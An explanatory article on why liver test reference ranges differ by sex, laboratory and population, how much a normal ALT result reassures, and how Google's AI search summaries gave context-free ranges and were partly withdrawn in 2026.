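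The range therefore depends on who the volunteers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy men average 26 on some test with a standard deviation of 7, and healthy women average 18 with a standard deviation of 5. If the results follow a bell curve, the middle 95% lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

men: 26 ± 1.96 × 7, or 12 to 40

women: 18 ± 1.96 × 5, or 8 to 28

A result of 35 is unremarkable for a man, since about 10% of healthy men have a higher one. Only about 3 in 10,000 healthy women do. (Real results are often skewed, so laboratories transform the data or read off percentiles, but the principle is the same.)

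The standard guideline recommends at least 120 people per range, so separate ranges for men and women in three age bands would require at least 720 volunteers. The number needed is one reason many tests have a single range even though groups differ. Timbrell cites a comparison of 50 common tests that found differences between racial and ethnic groups in more than half of them, but only one of those tests had ethnicity-specific ranges. Pregnancy also affects results. It lowers albumin, a protein on the usual liver panel, because the blood contains more water.

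A patient with a normal result wants to know the probability that they are healthy, P(healthy | normal result). Even the right range gives only P(normal result | healthy), which is set at 95%. Calculating the probability the patient wants also requires knowing how common the disease is and how often people who have it get a normal result.

### A woman with an ALT of 35

ALT (alanine transaminase) is an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells. Suppose a woman's result is 35 units per litre (U/L). Mayo Clinic's *Liver function tests* gives a normal range of 7 to 55, which includes her result. Cleveland Clinic's *Liver Tests* gives 4 to 19 for women, so her result is almost twice the upper limit.

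Sex explains part of the difference. Mayo Clinic says its figures are typical for adult men and might be slightly different for women. But the two hospitals also give different upper limits for men, 55 and 40.

Other published limits also differ. Park, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Low Alanine Aminotransferase Cut-Off for Predicting Liver Outcomes*, give a conventional limit of 40 for both sexes and a lower one that the American College of Gastroenterology proposed. *Borderline liver enzyme patterns and their metabolic–inflammatory signatures* uses the limits of one hospital's laboratory.

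| Source of the upper limit | Women | Men | A woman with 35 | A man with 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | not given | 55 | normal by the men's limit | normal |
| Conventional limit | 40 | 40 | normal | normal |
| Hospital laboratory | 25 | 35 | raised | normal |
| Cleveland Clinic | 19 | 40 | raised | normal |
| American College of Gastroenterology | 19–25 | 29–33 | raised | raised |

Park and colleagues report upper limits that vary across laboratories from 31 to 55 for women and from 35 to 79 for men. *Mild Hypertransaminasemia in Primary Care* attributes some of this variation to different instruments and methods, and some to different reference populations.

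Choosing the population for a normal range is difficult because fatty liver disease is so common. *Embedding assessment of liver fibrosis into routine diabetic review in primary care* (Mansour, Grapes and colleagues, 2021) puts its prevalence at 25% to 30% of adults, and most cases cause no symptoms until late. A group of volunteers who feel well will therefore include many people with the disease, and their results raise the upper limit. Lower values for that limit come from research that excluded people with viral hepatitis, diabetes or excess weight. Both kinds of range describe "healthy" people, but they use different definitions of health.

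### Why a normal result does not rule out liver disease

ALT reflects liver damage happening at the time of the blood test. Scarring, or fibrosis, builds up over years and remains after liver cells start leaking less of the enzyme, so someone can have a badly scarred liver and a normal ALT level.

Mansour and colleagues looked for liver scarring in everyone over 35 with type 2 diabetes who came for an annual review at two practices in north-east England. They calculated a risk score from routine blood results and the patient's age, then scanned most of the people with a high score. Ordinary care had identified only three patients with advanced liver disease, and they found another 20. The patients they sent for a scan had an average ALT of 31, which is below the conventional limit.

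Working out how much a normal result should reassure someone requires data from people whose livers doctors have examined directly. In *Identifying MASLD Patients with MASH or Significant Fibrosis*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 404 patients with fatty liver disease at two Chinese hospitals, all of whom had a biopsy. Of these patients, 67% had significant scarring, as did 50% of the 130 with a normal ALT (below 50 for men and 40 for women).

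That 50% is far too high for the general public, because doctors order a biopsy when they already suspect serious disease. The change in odds is more informative than the 50% figure, since a normal ALT halved the odds of scarring, from about 2:1 to 1:1.

If a normal result also halves the odds of advanced liver disease elsewhere, its usefulness still depends on the starting probability. In the English practices, 4.8% of the patients with diabetes had advanced liver disease, and halving the odds lowers that to about 2.5%. This calculation is rough because the two studies define disease differently and hospital patients are unlike people at a routine review. But it explains why the same normal result can be fairly reassuring for one person and almost useless for another.

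### What Google showed and what it removed

AI Overviews are summaries, written by a language model, that Google shows above the ordinary search results. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* explains that the system uses the company's normal ranking of web pages and provides links to pages that support the summary.

For an investigation published in early January 2026, the Guardian searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", among other health topics. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), the newspaper found that the summary gave "masses of numbers, little context" and did not account for the patient's characteristics. Experts warned that someone with severe liver disease might conclude that their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

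On 11 January, the newspaper reported that Google had removed the summaries for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test), still produced one. Google said it was reviewing these examples, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. Within hours, the technology site TechCrunch found that the variants no longer produced summaries, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

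Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, welcomed the removals but expected differently worded searches to produce misleading answers. She also complained that the summaries listed the tests in bold, so readers could easily miss that the numbers might not apply to their own test. She added that the summaries did not warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.

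Her second complaint would still apply if Google had matched every range to the reader's age and sex. That would have corrected the reference class, but an ALT of 15 in a woman with a scarred liver would still have been within the normal range.

Google declined to comment on individual removals. It said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate" and that reputable websites supported it. It told Gizmodo that the vast majority of its summaries were accurate, and said it makes broad improvements when they lack context.

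This defence is partly plausible. Mayo Clinic is a reputable source, and its ALT range of 7 to 55 is accurate for the men it describes. But a summary that copied the range without saying it applies to adult men would still mislead a woman with a result of 35.

Checking summaries against their sources would probably not catch this. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims lacked support in the cited page. A range copied from a hospital's website would pass that check because the page supports it.

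The numbers may also have come from another country. In *Search At Your Own Risk As Google's AI Hallucinates Liver Test*, Okpanachi traces them to the website of Max Healthcare, an Indian hospital group, but gives no further evidence. If the numbers did come from there, the headline is doubtful, because a model that copies numbers from a real page has not hallucinated them.

After Google removed the summaries, Gizmodo found that people who typed the two questions still saw ranges, now in short excerpts from ordinary websites. An excerpt can also lack context, but a reader who sees 55 on one site and 19 on another at least learns that the limits differ and can see which hospital each number comes from.

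### Evidence of harm

The Independent and Gizmodo both describe what could happen to a patient who trusted the summaries. The warnings come from people who know liver disease well, and the harm they describe is plausible, but neither article identifies anyone who missed an appointment or received a late diagnosis because of the summaries.

For a summary to cause harm, the reader would need to have either a result above their own laboratory's range or a disease that the test missed. They would also have to believe the summary over the laboratory's range and any doctor who explained the result, and then delay care long enough to affect their health. Each step is possible, but nobody knows how often they all happen together.

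According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said in January 2026 that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users send it a health question every week. At that scale, even a very rare chain of errors would affect some people.

The British Liver Trust, now called Liver UK, raised the subject again in November, when it joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and other charities in an open letter asking the British government to set safety standards for AI-generated health information (Liver UK, 2026). The charities object that AI answers can present information from other countries that is wrong for people in the UK. They also cite three survey figures, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

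- Six in ten British clinicians say they have had to correct misinformation that AI generated. This is good evidence that wrong answers reach patients and that some patients repeat them to a clinician. It is weaker evidence of injury, because these are the cases in which somebody noticed the error.
- Four in ten people reported seeing misleading health information online in late 2025, up from one in ten in 2023. The figure covers all online information, and people may also have become better at spotting errors or quicker to suspect them.
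- More than a third of people aged 18 to 24 know someone who came to serious harm after a health decision based on false or misleading information. This is the only one of the three about harm, and it is not specific to AI.

The last figure also sounds more alarming than it is, because one person's misfortune can be known to many friends. Suppose that each respondent would hear about such an event among 100 acquaintances, and that 1 person in 250 has suffered one. The share of respondents who know at least one victim is then

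1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

So a third of young people could know a victim even if only 0.4% of people were victims.

Tests of chatbots' answers leave the same gap, because they don't measure what patients do next. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit in *BMJ Open* of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. In February 2025, researchers asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five areas, such as cancer and nutrition, and judged half of the answers to be inaccurate and incomplete. The test of ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency also measured only what the chatbot recommended. The Florida man who blames ChatGPT for the late treatment of his blood clot alleges the whole sequence, from advice to delay to injury, in a lawsuit.

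### False reassurance and false alarm

The liver case drew attention to false reassurance, but a wrong range can also cause needless worry. A woman with a result of 35 may wrongly relax if a summary gives everyone the men's limit of 40, while a man with the same result may worry for no reason if it gives everyone the women's limit of 19.

False alarms also occur when the range is right. One healthy person in 20 falls outside the range on any single test, and most people have several at once. Okpanachi lists six tests in Google's summary. If their results were independent, the chance that a healthy person would be outside at least one range would be

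1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Liver test results tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is probably lower. Timbrell notes that an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so repeating the test is a sensible first response.

Lowering the upper limit misses fewer people with significant scarring but flags more people without it. Ma and colleagues tried limits of 30 for men and 19 for women on the 130 patients whose ALT was normal by the usual standard. The middle column below gives their results, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The right-hand column applies the same rates to 1,000 imaginary people with a normal ALT, of whom 2.5% have significant scarring.

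| | Hospital patients | Imaginary group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a normal ALT | 130 | 1,000 |
| With scarring, all missed at the usual limit | 65 | 25 |
| Still missed at the lower limit | 15 | 6 |
| False alarms at the lower limit | 39 | 585 |
| False alarms per extra case found | 0.8 | about 30 |

The lower limit adds more detected cases than false alarms in the hospital, but about 30 false alarms for every extra case in the imaginary group, only because the disease is rarer there. The figure of 585 is probably too high, since people without fatty liver disease tend to have lower results. Still, the comparison shows why no single limit suits everyone who might ask Google the question.

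The two errors also differ in the harm they can do. A false alarm over a mildly raised ALT may lead to another blood test, some months of worry and perhaps an ultrasound scan. Cleveland Clinic quotes a liver specialist who recommends further investigation if the result stays abnormal for more than six months. False reassurance can do far more harm to the few people it affects. The English screening programme found liver cancer in two patients without symptoms, and one of them could still have surgery intended to cure it.

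A chatbot can make a false alarm much worse by giving a relative risk without the absolute risk. Park and colleagues followed 338,216 Koreans without known liver disease for about ten years. Women with an ALT above 19 died of liver disease at 4.8 times the rate of other women, after adjustment for age, weight, alcohol and other factors. But only 360 people in the whole study, or 0.11%, died of liver disease. If women's average risk was no higher than that, the risk for women with an ALT above 19 was at most about 0.5%.

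A search engine can avoid much of this without survey data, because the best available range is usually on the patient's report. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, requires laboratories to print a range for the patient's age and sex next to each result. That range also fits the laboratory's equipment, which a website can't identify. A useful summary would refer readers to that range and say that a normal result doesn't rule out liver disease, especially in people who have diabetes, are very overweight or drink heavily.
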